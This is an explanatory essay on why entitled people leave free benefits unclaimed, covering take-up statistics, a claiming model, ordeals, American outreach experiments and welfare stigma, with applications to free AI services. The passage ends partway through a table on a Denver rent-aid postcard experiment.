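# Why free AI services may go unclaimed, and what that implies

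## What take-up is and why free things go unclaimed

Take-up is the extent to which people get what they are entitled to. Economists and government statisticians use the term mostly for public benefits, such as income top-ups for pensioners, tax credits for low earners and help with buying food. In most schemes that require an application, some of the people who qualify receive nothing, and in a few schemes the majority receive nothing. Charities and health services have the same problem when they offer free help. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer case, as companies and governments have begun to give AI services away, and making a service free does not determine who will get help from it.

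A person is entitled to a benefit when they satisfy its rules, whether or not they know that it exists. The take-up rate is the share of the entitled who get it. Non-take-up is being entitled and not getting it, whatever the reason. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) produces the official British figures, and DWP's *Background information and methodology for financial year ending 2024* (2025) defines the rate in this way:

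take-up rate = recipients ÷ (recipients + entitled people who do not receive)

Suppose 800 residents of a town qualify for a free bus pass and 500 of them hold one. The take-up rate is 500 ÷ 800, or 62.5%, and non-take-up is 37.5%. A year later 550 residents hold passes, but 100 more people have reached the qualifying age. The rate is now 550 ÷ 900, or about 61%, so take-up has fallen even though more people have passes.

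For cash benefits, DWP also calculates take-up by money, dividing what it paid by what it would have paid if everyone entitled had claimed. The two rates differ when the people who don't claim are entitled to unusually small or large amounts. If 500 people receive £50 a week and another 300 could claim only £20 a week, take-up is 62.5% by number of people and about 81% by money.

### National figures

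Pension Credit is a benefit that tops up the income of poorer pensioners in Great Britain to a guaranteed level, which in the year to March 2024 was £201.05 a week for a single person and £306.85 for a couple. In that year 62% of those entitled received it, down from 65% a year earlier, according to Credit Connect's *Up to £2.5bn Pension Credit goes unclaimed by 950,000 eligible families* (2025). The charity Age UK's *Pension Credit* puts the average loss to those who went without at £50 a week, or £2,600 a year, and the total at £2.1 billion. The Department for Work and Pensions has since released estimates for 2024/25, according to UK Parliament's *Pensioners* (2026).

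Another ministerial answer, in UK Parliament's *Pension Credit* (2026), reports that almost 30,000 more households received the main part of the benefit in March 2026 than in February 2025. As in the town with the bus passes, this does not show that take-up rose, because the number of entitled pensioners may also have grown.

Other rich countries have similar gaps. Frey and Hyee, in a chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gathered estimates from several member countries. Most of their figures are non-take-up rates, which the table converts to take-up rates.

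| Country | Benefit | Take-up rate |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Social assistance, working age | 49–63% |
| Belgium | Heating allowance | 35% or less |
| France | Minimum income benefit (RSA), in a given quarter | about 66% |
| France | Minimum pension, single people aged 65 and over | 50% |
| Germany | Minimum income benefit, working age | 44% in one study, 63–65% in a later one |
| United Kingdom | Child Benefit, 2016–17 | 93% |
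| United Kingdom | Working Tax Credit, 2016–17 | 65% |
| United States | Earned Income Tax Credit, 2011–17 | about 80% |
| United States | Food aid (SNAP), 2019 | 82% |

Child Benefit, at the top, went to nearly all families with children, so parents had little reason to doubt that they qualified. The Belgian heating allowance, at the bottom, is a payment for a single purpose. Small entitlements seem to go unclaimed in Britain too. *Missing Out 2025* (2025), by Policy in Practice, a firm that sells benefits software, finds that the largest numbers of missed claims are for cheap broadband tariffs, water discounts and help with local tax. Help with local tax is also among the largest unclaimed sums, along with Carer's Allowance and Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit.

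### Counting the people who qualify

All these rates rely on a weak estimate of how many people are entitled. DWP knows how many households receive Pension Credit because it pays them, but it has no list of those that could receive it. Its statisticians therefore take a yearly survey of household incomes, match the respondents to payment records, and run those who receive nothing through a computer model of the benefit rules. Households that qualify in the model count as entitled non-recipients. The statisticians then scale the sample up to the whole country.

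The 2023/24 sample held just over 5,000 pensioner households, down from almost 8,000 the year before, and only 32% of the eligible households approached took part. The range DWP publishes around each estimate covers only sampling error, not errors from pensioners misstating their savings or from mistakes in the modelled rules. The survey also excludes care homes. DWP concedes that its sample may contain too many or too few non-recipients "by large amounts", and that reweighting cannot correct this because nobody knows the true number.

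The uncertainty may explain some of the confusion in public debate. Credit Connect reports that 950,000 families are missing out on Pension Credit, while Age UK's *Can combining pension credit and housing benefit help tackle pensioner poverty* gives a figure of 820,000 households for the same year. If 820,000 are missing out and the take-up rate is 62%, about 1.34 million receive it. With the same number of recipients but 950,000 missing out, the take-up rate would be about 58.5%.

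In Germany the choice of method may have mattered much more. One study estimated non-take-up of the main working-age benefit at 56% in 2014, and a later one, which linked survey answers to official records, put it at 35–37%. Some of the fall could be real because the years differ. But linking also removes a known error, because people in surveys often forget a benefit or misname it and so appear not to have claimed it. Counting recipients can also be difficult. Scottish Government's *Take-up Rates of Scottish Benefits* (2025) gives no rate for disability and carer benefits, partly because DWP was still transferring cases to the Scottish agency.

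None of this makes the gap disappear. The lower German estimate still leaves more than a third of those entitled without the benefit.

### A model of claiming

Economists explain non-take-up by comparing what a person expects to gain from a claim with what the claim costs them. In its simplest form, a person claims if

p × q × V > H + S

V is what the benefit would be worth to the person. The probability they assign to qualifying is p, and the probability they assign to the offer working as promised, with no hidden catch, is q. Both are between 0 and 1. H is the hassle of claiming, which includes time, effort and paperwork. S is stigma, the shame or fear of being judged, which has its own theory and its own measurement problem. A person who has never heard of the benefit does not make the comparison.

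If the thing were for sale, its price would appear on the right-hand side with H and S. Making it free sets the price to zero but leaves the other terms unchanged.

The terms match the four barriers that Frey and Hyee find throughout the research: poor information, hassle, stigma and low expected value. People's belief that they qualify deserves more attention than it usually gets. In an OECD survey of 27 countries, 36% of respondents were unsure whether they would qualify for benefits and 33% were unsure how to apply. *Pension credit claims fall*, from the British consumer group Which?, describes pensioners who assume that a home, savings or a private pension rules them out, though none of these does so automatically. Some doubt is justified, however. *Pension credit claims drop as dust settles after winter fuel payment U-turn*, from the investment firm AJ Bell, reports that in a recent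 period 61% of claims succeeded and nearly 100,000 did not. People whose claims fail have still spent the effort, so p multiplies the value in the formula but not the hassle.

As an example of the model, suppose a city offers every resident a free AI assistant for official letters and forms. Three people hear of it: an accountant who already pays for a similar tool, a shopkeeper who writes to suppliers and the tax office every month, and a widower whose wife used to handle all the paperwork. Each thinks it 80% likely that they qualify and 75% likely that the offer is sound, so p × q is 0.6. Registration costs each of them £30 in time and trouble, plus £10 in embarrassment.

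| Person | Value over a year | Expected value | Hassle plus stigma | Claims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | £50 | £30 | £40 | No |
| Shopkeeper | £200 | £120 | £40 | Yes |
| Widower | £500 | £300 | £40 | Yes |

The service is free to all three, but the accountant turns it down because it is worth little to someone who already has one. Anyone who values it at less than about £67 (the £40 cost divided by 0.6) will do the same. If doubt lowered p × q to 0.3, the same £40 would put off everyone who values the service at less than about £133.

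Pension Credit does not fit this picture well. Suppose a claim takes ten hours and an hour is worth £15, so the hassle is equivalent to losing £150. With an average of £2,600 a year at stake, a pensioner who feels no shame should claim even if they think their chance of success is only 6%. Hassle on this scale cannot explain why 38% of those entitled don't claim, if they all make this calculation. Presumably many of them have never made it, think their chances are near zero, or feel a great deal of shame.

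People may also go without a benefit because they keep putting off the claim. A pensioner who can claim on any day chooses each day between claiming now and claiming tomorrow. Waiting a day costs them about £7 of benefit. But if a chore feels even 10% worse today than it would tomorrow, putting off hassle equivalent to £150 brings £15 of relief, so they wait. The next day they face the same choice. Economists call this present bias, and it can cause a modest claim form to delay a large payment for years.

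A change in British policy provided a rough test of the model. In July 2024 the government announced that it would stop paying the Winter Fuel Payment, a yearly £200 or £300 towards heating, to most pensioners who were not on Pension Credit. Age UK reports that from then until May 2025, awards of Pension Credit were 57% higher than in the same period a year earlier. The link made a Pension Credit claim worth more, so the rise fits the model. But it added a few hundred pounds to a benefit already worth £2,600 on average, and heavy news coverage and a government publicity campaign also drew attention to the benefit. Unless the new claimants had unusually small entitlements, learning of the benefit probably prompted more of them to claim than the extra money did.

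### The dispute over ordeals

In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982), Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that some of the hassle that keeps people away may be worth keeping, because it can direct more of the help to those who need it most. An agency often cannot see how much each applicant needs its help, but a tedious procedure can screen out some of the people who would gain little, because they will not bother with it. Economists call a hassle defended on this ground an ordeal. It wastes the time of everyone who goes through with it, and Nichols and Zeckhauser accept that waste in exchange for better targeting.

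The trade is worth making in this invented example. A free service costs a council £120 a person. Of 100 people who would take it, 60 value it at £300 each and 40 at only £30. The council adds a form that takes each applicant effort worth £40, so the 40 who value the service at £30 drop out. The council saves £4,800. The other 60 put in effort worth £2,400, and the 40 lose £1,200 of value. If a pound counts the same whoever holds it, the form leaves the town £1,200 better off.

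Now suppose that ten of the 60 also can't complete the form, perhaps because they read poorly or are ill. The council saves £6,000 in all, but the remaining 50 put in effort worth £2,000, the ten lose £3,000 and the others lose £1,200. The gain has become a loss of £200.

The reply to Nichols and Zeckhauser is that hassle may screen out the people least able to cope with it. Frey and Hyee, drawing on work by the economists Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo, observe that learning about a programme is often hardest for those in greatest need, including people who are frail or disabled or who speak another language. They also cite experimental evidence that money worries use up the attention needed to make a claim.

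Suppose the accountant registers in minutes and without embarrassment, at a cost of £10, while the widower has to borrow a computer for the identity check. His hassle is £160 and his stigma £30. He has also read about online fraud, and his p × q is only 0.3. His expected value is £150 against costs of £190, so he stays away. Under the same decision rule, the accountant signs up, with an expected value of £30 against costs of £10, even though the service has a higher expected value for the widower.

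Both sides can find support in the national figures. Take-up of the French minimum income benefit is lowest among groups that include homeowners and couples without children, some of whom may have other resources, as defenders of ordeals would expect. But those who don't claim it lose an average of €330 a month, which is hard to dismiss as trivial. In the United States, eligible households with low incomes claim the Earned Income Tax Credit less often than others, and older people are less likely to take up food aid. These patterns are only suggestive, because awareness and benefit size vary along with hassle. Field experiments with letters and personal help separate these causes better.

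The original argument justifies an ordeal by the money it saves on the people it deters, and cheap digital services may save too little for that. If the council's service cost £5 a head instead of £120, turning 40 people away would save £200, but the town would still lose £3,600 worth of effort and value. When one more user adds almost nothing to the bill, saving money is a very weak reason for an ordeal.

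### Barriers, reasoned refusals and paternalism

The accountant in the first version of the example and the widower in the second both count as non-take-up. The widower would use the assistant if registering were easier and he had better grounds to trust it, while the accountant understands the offer and has no use for it. A barrier is a false belief, or a burden somebody could remove, that stops a person from claiming something they would otherwise claim. A refusal is reasoned if the person would still decline with accurate information and an easy procedure.

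The value of a service does not determine whether someone who leaves it unclaimed is refusing it or facing a barrier. A woman who could save hours with a free assistant may decline it because she does not want a company to hold her letters. That is a reasoned refusal if she has understood the terms, but if she has misread them, she faces a barrier. Stigma is harder to classify. An agency could remove the shame that an officious clerk provokes, but a lifelong conviction that one should not live on public money may be a value the person would stand by.

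Official statistics cannot separate the two, and DWP says it lacks the data to explain why people do not claim. Campaigners tend to treat the whole gap as a failure, as Safir (2026) does in *Call for a National Entitlements Take-Up Strategy*, written for a British pensioners' association. That is a reasonable first guess for a benefit worth £2,600 a year to people on low incomes, but the French data give some reason for caution. In France, 34% of eligible households go without the minimum income benefit in a given quarter, but only about 20% do so for three quarters running. Some of the others may be claiming late, and some may decide that a claim is not worth the trouble because they expect to need the money only briefly.

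The distinction matters because a remedy reaches everyone in the gap, including those who had good reason to stay out, and so it can be accused of paternalism. Paternalism, on a definition close to the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's, is interfering with a person's choice, without consent, for that person's own good. A leaflet about Pension Credit isn't paternalistic, because it interferes with nobody. Nor is an ordeal, which does interfere, but for the sake of the budget. Signing the accountant up without asking, because she would be better off, comes much closer, and how close depends on how easily she can leave. Defenders of such schemes call them "libertarian paternalism" when leaving is easy.

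The right take-up target for most free services is therefore the share of people who would claim if the decision depended only on their own judgment, rather than 100%. No government measures that share.

### Three predictions for free AI

The first prediction is that making an AI service free will not bring full take-up. Pension Credit is money, and everybody understands what money is worth, yet nearly four in ten of those entitled to it went without it. The worth of an AI service is harder to judge for someone who has never used one, and people may suspect a catch when a company gives something away. If a free AI service that required people to sign up matched the 93% take-up of British Child Benefit, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

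Second, small obstacles to claiming will matter a great deal. Many people, like the accountant, will expect a modest gain and not be quite sure of it, so an identity check or a short compulsory course will be enough to put them off. Others will mean to register and keep putting it off. If an organisation removed such a step and sign-ups barely rose, the model would be wrong about what holds people back.

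The third prediction is that many more people will claim a free AI service than use it, where claiming means obtaining access and using means drawing on the service often enough to benefit. Pension Credit payments continue after a single successful claim, but a chatbot helps only when someone thinks of a task, describes it and checks the answer, and each time they must decide again whether the result is worth the effort. Frey and Hyee note that the barriers to claiming social benefits can persist after enrolment, especially for poorer and less educated people with unreliable internet access or little time. If the same holds for AI, the number of accounts will overstate how many people a free service helps, especially in the groups that such offers are often meant to reach.

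## Letters and phone help for tax credits and food aid

Outreach can change particular terms of the claiming model. A letter can raise a person's estimate of their chance of qualifying, and a helper who fills in the form can reduce the hassle. Three large American experiments measured how many more people claim as a result. In each, a lottery decided who got which message or how much help, so the groups were alike on average and later differences in claiming came from the outreach.

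Researchers usually report the effect of the offer, which is the average difference between everyone who got an offer and everyone who did not. It includes people who threw the letter away, so a government can use it to estimate what a campaign will achieve across a whole mailing list.

### A second reminder about a tax credit

The Earned Income Tax Credit adds to the wages of low earners in the United States. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, pays it through the tax return, and people who owe no tax can receive it too. The IRS often mails a reminder to people who file a return and seem to qualify but have not claimed the credit, with a worksheet to sign and send back. About 76,000 Californians got this reminder for the 2009 tax year, and 41% of them responded.

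*Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (Bhargava and Manoli, 2015) tested ways to get the remaining people to claim their tax credit. In November 2010 the IRS wrote again to 35,050 people who had not responded, using several versions of the notice, the worksheet and the envelope. A typical recipient had an income of about $14,000 and stood to gain a little over $500. To claim it, they had to check a list of conditions, sign the worksheet and post it in a stamped envelope. Most people in a later survey expected this to take about 15 minutes.

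| Mailing | Share who claimed |
|---|---|
| Long notice, long worksheet | 14% |
| Short notice, short worksheet | 23% |
| Short notice with a possible amount in the headline, short worksheet | 31% |

The long notice was similar to the one these people had already ignored. The long worksheet added questions about conditions that all of them met, according to their tax records. Neither made anyone ineligible, but together they cut the response rate by nine percentage points. Even so, 14% of people claimed after receiving much the same package a second time, so failing to respond to the first notice is weak evidence that someone does not want the money.

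A flyer that explained the credit with a diagram lowered the response by four points, perhaps because it made the credit look harder to claim. Stating how long the worksheet would take did not raise claims, and neither did promising that honest mistakes would bring no penalty or using wording meant to reduce shame.

Among parents, a headline of "up to $3,043" raised the response by 13 points, while figures above $5,000 raised it by only about five. If people simply weighed the gain against the effort of claiming, the larger figures should have done better. Bhargava and Manoli suggest that some readers thought they would have heard of so large a sum if it were meant for them, which in the model's terms means that a bigger V lowered p. Their online survey of 2,800 people fits this explanation. A headline of $457, the most that a childless worker could get, did not clearly change the amount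 people expected, but it raised their estimate of their chance of qualifying by 24 percentage points.

Everyone in the experiment received a mailing, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of sending a second letter compared with sending none. The comparisons between mailings are sound, and the letters probably caused most of the claims, because the claims arrived in a wave after the mailing. More people also claimed in the following year (24.5%) than in the year before the experiment (15.8%).

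The letters told people about $26 million in unclaimed tax credits and led to claims for about $4 million. Bhargava and Manoli estimate that sending the best versions to every non-claimant in the country who files a return would cut the share of eligible people who don't claim from 25% to 22%. The remaining gap is large mainly because about two thirds of non-claimants don't file a return, so the IRS has no return showing that they qualify.

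### Phone help with food aid

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) gives low-income households money for groceries. Claiming it takes much more effort than returning a worksheet. An applicant must complete a form, document their identity, income and expenses, and attend an interview. In a survey from the late 1990s, applying took about five hours on average, though the government has since simplified some of the steps. In 2012, only 42% of entitled older people received SNAP, compared with 83% of all entitled people.

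*Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) reports an experiment with 31,888 Pennsylvanians aged 60 and over. All of them had Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, so they probably qualified for SNAP, but none were receiving it. A third were sent nothing. Another third got a letter from the head of the state's Department of Human Services with the department's phone number, and most of those who did not call got a reminder postcard eight weeks later. The last third got an almost identical letter and postcard, but the phone number was for Benefits Data Trust, a nonprofit whose staff filled in callers' applications, advised on documents and dealt with queries from the state. Staff spent an average of 47 minutes on the phone with each caller who went on to apply.

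| | No contact | Letter | Letter and phone help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the number | – | 29% | 30% |
| Applied within nine months | 8% | 15% | 24% |
| Enrolled within nine months | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| Average monthly benefit of those who enrolled | $146 | $115 | $101 |

The letter alone raised enrollment by about five percentage points, and the letter with phone help raised it by 12. Seven in ten people offered phone help never called, and they enrolled at the same rate as the group that heard nothing, so the whole effect came from the callers. Dividing 12 points by the 30% who called gives a rise of about 40 points among callers, which better measures what the help did for those who sought it.

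The two letters drew nearly the same share of calls, so the extra seven points must come from the help itself, not the promise of it. The state approved about three quarters of applications in every group. The advisers helped mainly by getting callers to apply, which 60% did with their help and 31% did without it.

The letter cost about $1 for each person on the list, or $20 for each extra enrollee, while the version with phone help cost $7, or $60 for each extra enrollee. For a state that already sends letters, adding the advisers costs $6 more per person and enrolls seven more people per hundred, which is about $85 for each additional enrollee. That is still small compared with the benefits new enrollees received, which averaged about $1,300 a year.

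The postcard deserves a mention too. Without it the letter's enrolment rate fell from 11% to 9%, and it cost about 35 cents.

### Six campaigns in California

In *Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?*, Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues (2022) tried to reach the people the IRS reminder misses. California has its own Earned Income Tax Credit, and a single parent of two who earned about $7,000 could receive up to $5,500 from the state and federal credits together. Many such families earn too little to have to file a tax return, but they must file one to get the money.

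In 2018 and 2019 the team ran six randomised trials, each with a control group that got no message. Four used a marketing firm's list of low-income households, and two used records of people already receiving food aid.

| Sender and medium | List | Households in trial | Effect on claiming, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, text (2018) | Marketing list | 639,243 | 0.00 |
| State tax agency or nonprofit, letter | Marketing list | 96,370 | 0.02 |
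| Nonprofit, text (2019) | Marketing list | 1,084,018 | −0.07 |
| State tax agency, letter | Marketing list, no return in three years | 204,285 | −0.06 |
| County welfare office, text (2018) | Food-aid recipients | 38,093 | 0.05 |
| County welfare office, text (2019) | Food-aid recipients | 47,102 | −0.13 |

None of these effects differs detectably from zero. The three largest trials rule out a rise of half a point or more, and the smaller ones rule out rises above 1 or 1.5 points. The messages also didn't lead more people to file a return.

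Some messages gave the average credit, some estimated the credit for that particular family, and some gave the address and opening hours of the nearest free tax clinic. People noticed them. About 10% of those who got a text with a link clicked on it, and a personal estimate raised the click rate from 8.7% to 11.6%. But after reading about the money, most recipients did nothing further.

### Why two worked and one did not

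The three experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | IRS reminder | Pennsylvania | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| People contacted | Had filed a return and seemed to qualify | On Medicaid and probably qualified | Low-income households, some of which already claimed |
| Task that remained | Sign and post a worksheet | Apply for SNAP, with or without an adviser | File a tax return |
| Sender | Federal tax agency | State welfare department | Nonprofit, state tax agency or county welfare office |

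Part of the contrast comes from dilution, because a message can't raise claiming among households that would claim anyway or aren't entitled. The year before, 41% of people on the marketing list and 74% of the food-aid recipients had filed a return. The largest trials rule out effects above about half a percentage point across the whole list. If one household in five on a list were entitled but not claiming, that limit would correspond to a rise of 2.5 points among those households. So the California messages may have had a small effect on the households they could help, but on that assumption it was at most about half the effect of the plain letter in Pennsylvania.

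The sender's reputation seems to explain less. One California trial also randomly assigned who signed the letter. Letters from the state tax agency drew website visits equal to 3.2% of the letters sent, against 1.0% for the little-known nonprofit, but they produced no more claims. Messages from county welfare offices, which already texted their food-aid clients about their cases, did no better. A known sender gets a message read, which may be necessary, and both of the successful experiments used government senders. But in California a known sender was not enough to increase claims.

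The work left to the recipient is the strongest of the three explanations, and the only one that both successful experiments tested directly. A shorter notice and worksheet raised take-up by nine points in the IRS mailing, and an adviser who did the paperwork raised it by seven in Pennsylvania. In California only the message changed, so a family that wanted help still had to find the clinic, bring the right documents and perhaps book an appointment. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo cite a similar result from an experiment on college aid, in which information alone had no detectable effect but information plus help with a streamlined form raised college enrolment by eight points.

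Linos and colleagues also consider the task of filing the most likely explanation, though they list others. A quarter of the non-filers could expect a credit of only $300 or less. A text that offers free money looks like a scam, and some immigrant families may have feared that the authorities would use a tax return against them. A trial would settle much of this by giving some Californians a return already filled in from official records and sending others only a text.

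### Small effects at scale

The California results look less surprising beside those of other government trials. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020), co-written by the leader of the California study, gathered all the trials that two American "nudge units" had run since 2015. Nudge units are government or consulting teams that apply psychology to public services, mostly through reworded letters and emails. The paper compared 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals. The average nudge raised the desired behaviour by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

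Most of the gap exists because the published figures were too high to begin with, not because nudges weaken when governments roll them out. The typical group in the journal trials had 484 people, compared with about 10,000 in the nudge units' trials. Suppose that a letter truly raises take-up by 1.4 percentage points, from 17%. With 484 people in each group, chance alone moves the measured difference by several points, so only a result of about 4.7 points or more will count as statistically significant. If researchers publish only the significant results, every published estimate of this letter's benefit will be at least three times the true figure.

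The 2020 paper attributed the whole gap to this selection. The published version, *RCTs to scale* (2022), attributed about 70% of the gap to selection and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For instance, academics more often met people face to face, while the nudge units sent letters and emails.

The IRS and Pennsylvania experiments were large enough that their results owe little to chance. But they tested favourable cases, in which the recipients were well chosen and the best versions made claiming much less work. A government sending a reworded letter to a broad list should expect a gain of one or two percentage points, and possibly none. Even a gain that small can be worthwhile when a letter costs a dollar.

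### Who comes in and who drops out

In Pennsylvania, outreach did not disproportionately enroll the people who needed SNAP most. SNAP pays less to people with higher incomes, so the fall in the average benefit from $146 to $101 means that the phone help drew in people who were better off. The people who enrolled only because of this help received roughly $79 a month. They also had fewer chronic illnesses and were more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language. The letter alone brought in people with much the same average benefit, so adding phone help increased enrollment without reaching needier people.

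As defenders of ordeals would predict, the additional people who enrolled when the hassle fell were less needy. But the number of needy enrollees can rise even as their share falls. About 1.1% of the group that heard nothing enrolled and received $194 a month, the most that a person living alone could get. With phone help, about 2.5% did, so the ordeal had been keeping out many poor people as well as the less poor.

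The defence of ordeals also holds only if people know what they are giving up. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo find signs that people underestimate what they would gain by applying, and that the neediest underestimate it most. When someone doesn't apply for that reason, it doesn't show that the benefit is worth little to them.

The people who never called were worse off than those who did. Their medical spending in the previous year averaged $13,656, against $7,316 for callers, and the researchers estimated that they could get a larger SNAP benefit. Phone help removes the hassle of the form, but only for people who have opened a letter, believed it and called.

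Taking help away had the opposite effect. The Social Security Administration, which runs the main American disability benefits, closed 118 local offices where staff helped people apply but did not decide who was disabled. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later. Applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%.

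Their test of targeting is whether an application becomes more likely to succeed when applying gets harder. If hassle deters mainly people who would not qualify, this ratio should be above 1:

(1 − fall in awards) ÷ (1 − fall in applications) = 0.84 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.93

Applications became about 7% less likely to succeed. A typical postcode had 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards each quarter. If all the lost awards would have gone to people who no longer applied, nearly four in five of those people would have qualified, compared with about half of applicants in general. But some of the losses may have been among people who still applied, without help, and were rejected. The losses were greatest among people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings.

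The added hassle came mostly from crowding at the neighbouring offices, where waits grew by about five minutes and processing by about three days. Longer drives accounted for only 4% of the lost applications. If applicants had given up because they calculated that the hassle outweighed the benefits, they would have had to value their time at $100 an hour. Nobody in this group earns that, so it is more likely that delay and confusion stopped people who had made no such calculation.

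Deshpande and Li estimate that the closings cost society $5.40 for every dollar they saved. This estimate depends on the government's standard of disability. If only the most severely disabled deserve support, the closings were a net gain, because they mostly deterred people with moderate conditions. Anyone who proposes using ordeals to improve targeting therefore has to specify whom the program is meant to help.

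Several things could reconcile the two studies. A disability claim requires medical records and long forms, and people with little education often have difficulty with forms. The theory of ordeals works best when the burden is time that better-off people are reluctant to spend. Deshpande and Li cite an Indonesian experiment in which requiring people to apply in person for a welfare programme kept out mainly richer households. In the IRS mailing, by contrast, the burden was dense text, and the simpler notice raised the response by 8.4 points among parents whose incomes were below the group's average and by 3.6 points among those above it. The two studies also covered different people, since the closings affected those already trying to claim, while the Pennsylvania letters went to people who had not tried.

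Together, the results give an agency little reason to keep a complicated form as a way of targeting aid, or to expect a phone line to reach those in greatest need.

### An AI adviser

The Pennsylvania advisers asked questions, filled in forms and explained which documents to send. An AI assistant could attempt much of this for less money. To match the advisers' results in the experiment, it would have to enrol about 1,350 of the roughly 3,000 people who call for every 10,000 sent a letter. With only the state's own phone line, about 690 of the callers enrol.

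Suppose an AI assistant did everything as well as the advisers, except that it wrongly told one in ten of those 1,350 people that they did not qualify. It would enrol 1,215 people, which is a large gain for a state that now sends only letters but 135 fewer than before for a state that uses it to replace its advisers. The same error rate can therefore be acceptable in one state and not in another. The 135 people wrongly turned away may also be worse off than if they had never called, because they now have a reason not to try again. An assistant that helps with the form but refers everyone who seems not to qualify to a human would avoid most of this harm.

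Cheaper advice would not by itself help the 7,000 people who don't call. An AI service that people have to open themselves has the same weakness as a phone line.

### When outreach presses or insults

Giving people plain information is not paternalistic, but a letter can also work by misleading them or wearing them down. In the IRS mailing, some parents of one or two children read a headline offering up to $5,657, which only larger families could get. Parents who claimed received about $1,500 on average. The headline was true of the programme but misleading for those readers. It also brought in fewer claims than a headline with a smaller figure, so being honest would not have reduced claims.

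The Pennsylvania letter was fairer, since it gave the average benefit of $119 a month. But it also said that a call could save "hundreds of dollars each year", and 37% of those who enrolled with phone help received the minimum of $16 a month, or $192 a year. Some of them might have declined if the letter had mentioned the minimum. The advisers may also have led a few people to go further with their applications than they wanted to. A larger share of the rejected applications in the phone-help group failed because the applicant withdrew or missed an appointment, though this also shows that people were still free to drop out.

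A reasonable test of outreach is whether it would still work on someone who knew everything the sender knows. A reminder passes because people forget things, but an inflated headline fails, and so do repeated letters to someone who has already said no. A box marked "do not write to me again" would let an agency tell people who have refused from people who forgot.

Another complaint is that a targeted letter insults the recipient, because it shows that the agency searched its records for poor people and included the recipient among them. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson imagined a State Equality Board that sends people money with letters explaining that they are disabled, untalented or ugly. She was criticizing a theory of justice, not welfare outreach, but a clumsy letter about food aid could come close to being just as insulting.

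The best reply is that Anderson's letters are insulting because of the reason they give. "You may qualify" refers to a rule that applies to everyone and is not a judgment of the reader's abilities or worth. Pennsylvania also knew from its Medicaid records that these people had low incomes before it wrote to them. If the state had kept quiet, it would still have known this, and about one in eight of them would have gone without food aid that they chose to take once someone offered to help.

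An agency that still fears giving offence can write to everybody. If one resident in ten belongs to the group that the Pennsylvania letter was meant for, writing to every resident would raise the cost of each extra enrollee from $20 to about $200, which is still well below a year's benefit for the typical new enrollee. The bigger drawback is that some residents who do not qualify would spend hours on an application that is bound to fail.

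## Stigma in asking for help and in using AI

In the claiming model, S stands for shame and the fear of other people's judgement. In 1983, the economist Robert Moffitt became the first to include such a term in a formal model. He wanted to explain why many Americans turned down welfare payments, which makes little sense if more income always leaves a person better off. He proposed that receiving welfare causes psychological discomfort that earning wages does not.

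The cost could be flat, so that a person feels the same shame whether the benefit is $20 a week or $200. It could also be variable, so that each dollar of welfare is worth less to them than a dollar they earned. Leaving aside doubts about eligibility, a person claims if

g × V > H + S

where g is the worth of a welfare dollar compared with an earned one, and S is the flat cost. Suppose g is 0.5 and both the hassle and the flat cost are zero. The left-hand side is still positive, so everyone claims. A variable cost therefore can't explain non-take-up on its own. A flat cost can, because it keeps away anyone whose benefit is too small to outweigh it. Moffitt tested both on survey data about single women and the main American cash benefit for families, and found evidence only of the flat cost, as Manchester and Mumford (2008) explain in *How Costly is Welfare Stigma?*

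Moffitt's stigma term covered everything unpleasant about claiming, including queues and forms. To separate shame from time, Manchester and Mumford studied single mothers who could get food stamps, a second food programme for mothers and young children, or both. They assumed that a mother feels the shame once, however many programmes she joins, but spends time on each. On that assumption, the time was equivalent to losing about $9 a week and the shame to losing about $215.

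The second figure, more than $11,000 a year, is hard to believe as a measure of shame alone. The method assumes that every mother knows about both programmes and weighs the benefits against the drawbacks, so it counts a mother as ashamed even if she had never heard of a programme or kept putting off the form.

Manchester and Mumford's estimates are also relevant to the dispute over ordeals. They found lower psychological costs among women who placed a higher value on leisure. This is the opposite of the pattern in which shame might improve targeting, by deterring people who could work but would rather not.

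S also combines two feelings that call for different remedies. A discreet envelope would reassure someone who fears only the neighbours' opinion, but it would not help someone who would think less of herself for receiving the benefit. *Stigma and the Social Safety Net* (Lasky-Fink, Linos and Wallace, 2026) introduces a survey scale that separates the two. "I would be ashamed if I received" the benefit measures internalised stigma, and "Other people would look down on me if they knew" measures anticipated stigma. The scale also covers how people expect officials to treat them and what they themselves think of claimants.

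Among low-income Americans, a one-standard-deviation rise in internalised stigma was associated with a 19-point fall in the share willing to apply. Fear of others' judgement was more weakly associated with willingness to apply. The survey asked about hypothetical applications, though, and someone who has already decided not to apply may give shame as the reason. The survey also suggests that stigma can reduce take-up by making it harder to claim, since people with a low opinion of claimants were much more willing to impose paperwork and work requirements on them.

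### Letters that tell tenants it is not their fault

During the Covid-19 pandemic, American cities had far more money than usual to help tenants who were behind on rent, and many struggled to distribute it. In *It's Not Your Fault*, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2022) tested whether wording that reduces shame brings in more applications for this aid.

The city of Austin, Texas, emailed 54,544 residents about the scheme. A random half got plain information. The other half got the same information, reworded to say that struggling with rent was nobody's fault, that many residents needed extra help because of the pandemic, and that the scheme existed to get eligible people the assistance they deserved. Of those who got the reworded email, 2.7% clicked through to the application page, compared with 2.0% of those who got the plain one. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers could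 not see who went on to apply, and in the California tax-credit trials people clicked without claiming.

The Denver experiment followed people further. It covered about 62,500 households that appeared to be renting, in neighbourhoods where many tenants risked losing their homes. A lottery determined whether each household got no postcard, a plain postcard or a reworded one.

| Within eight weeks | No postcard | Plain postcard | Reworded postcard |
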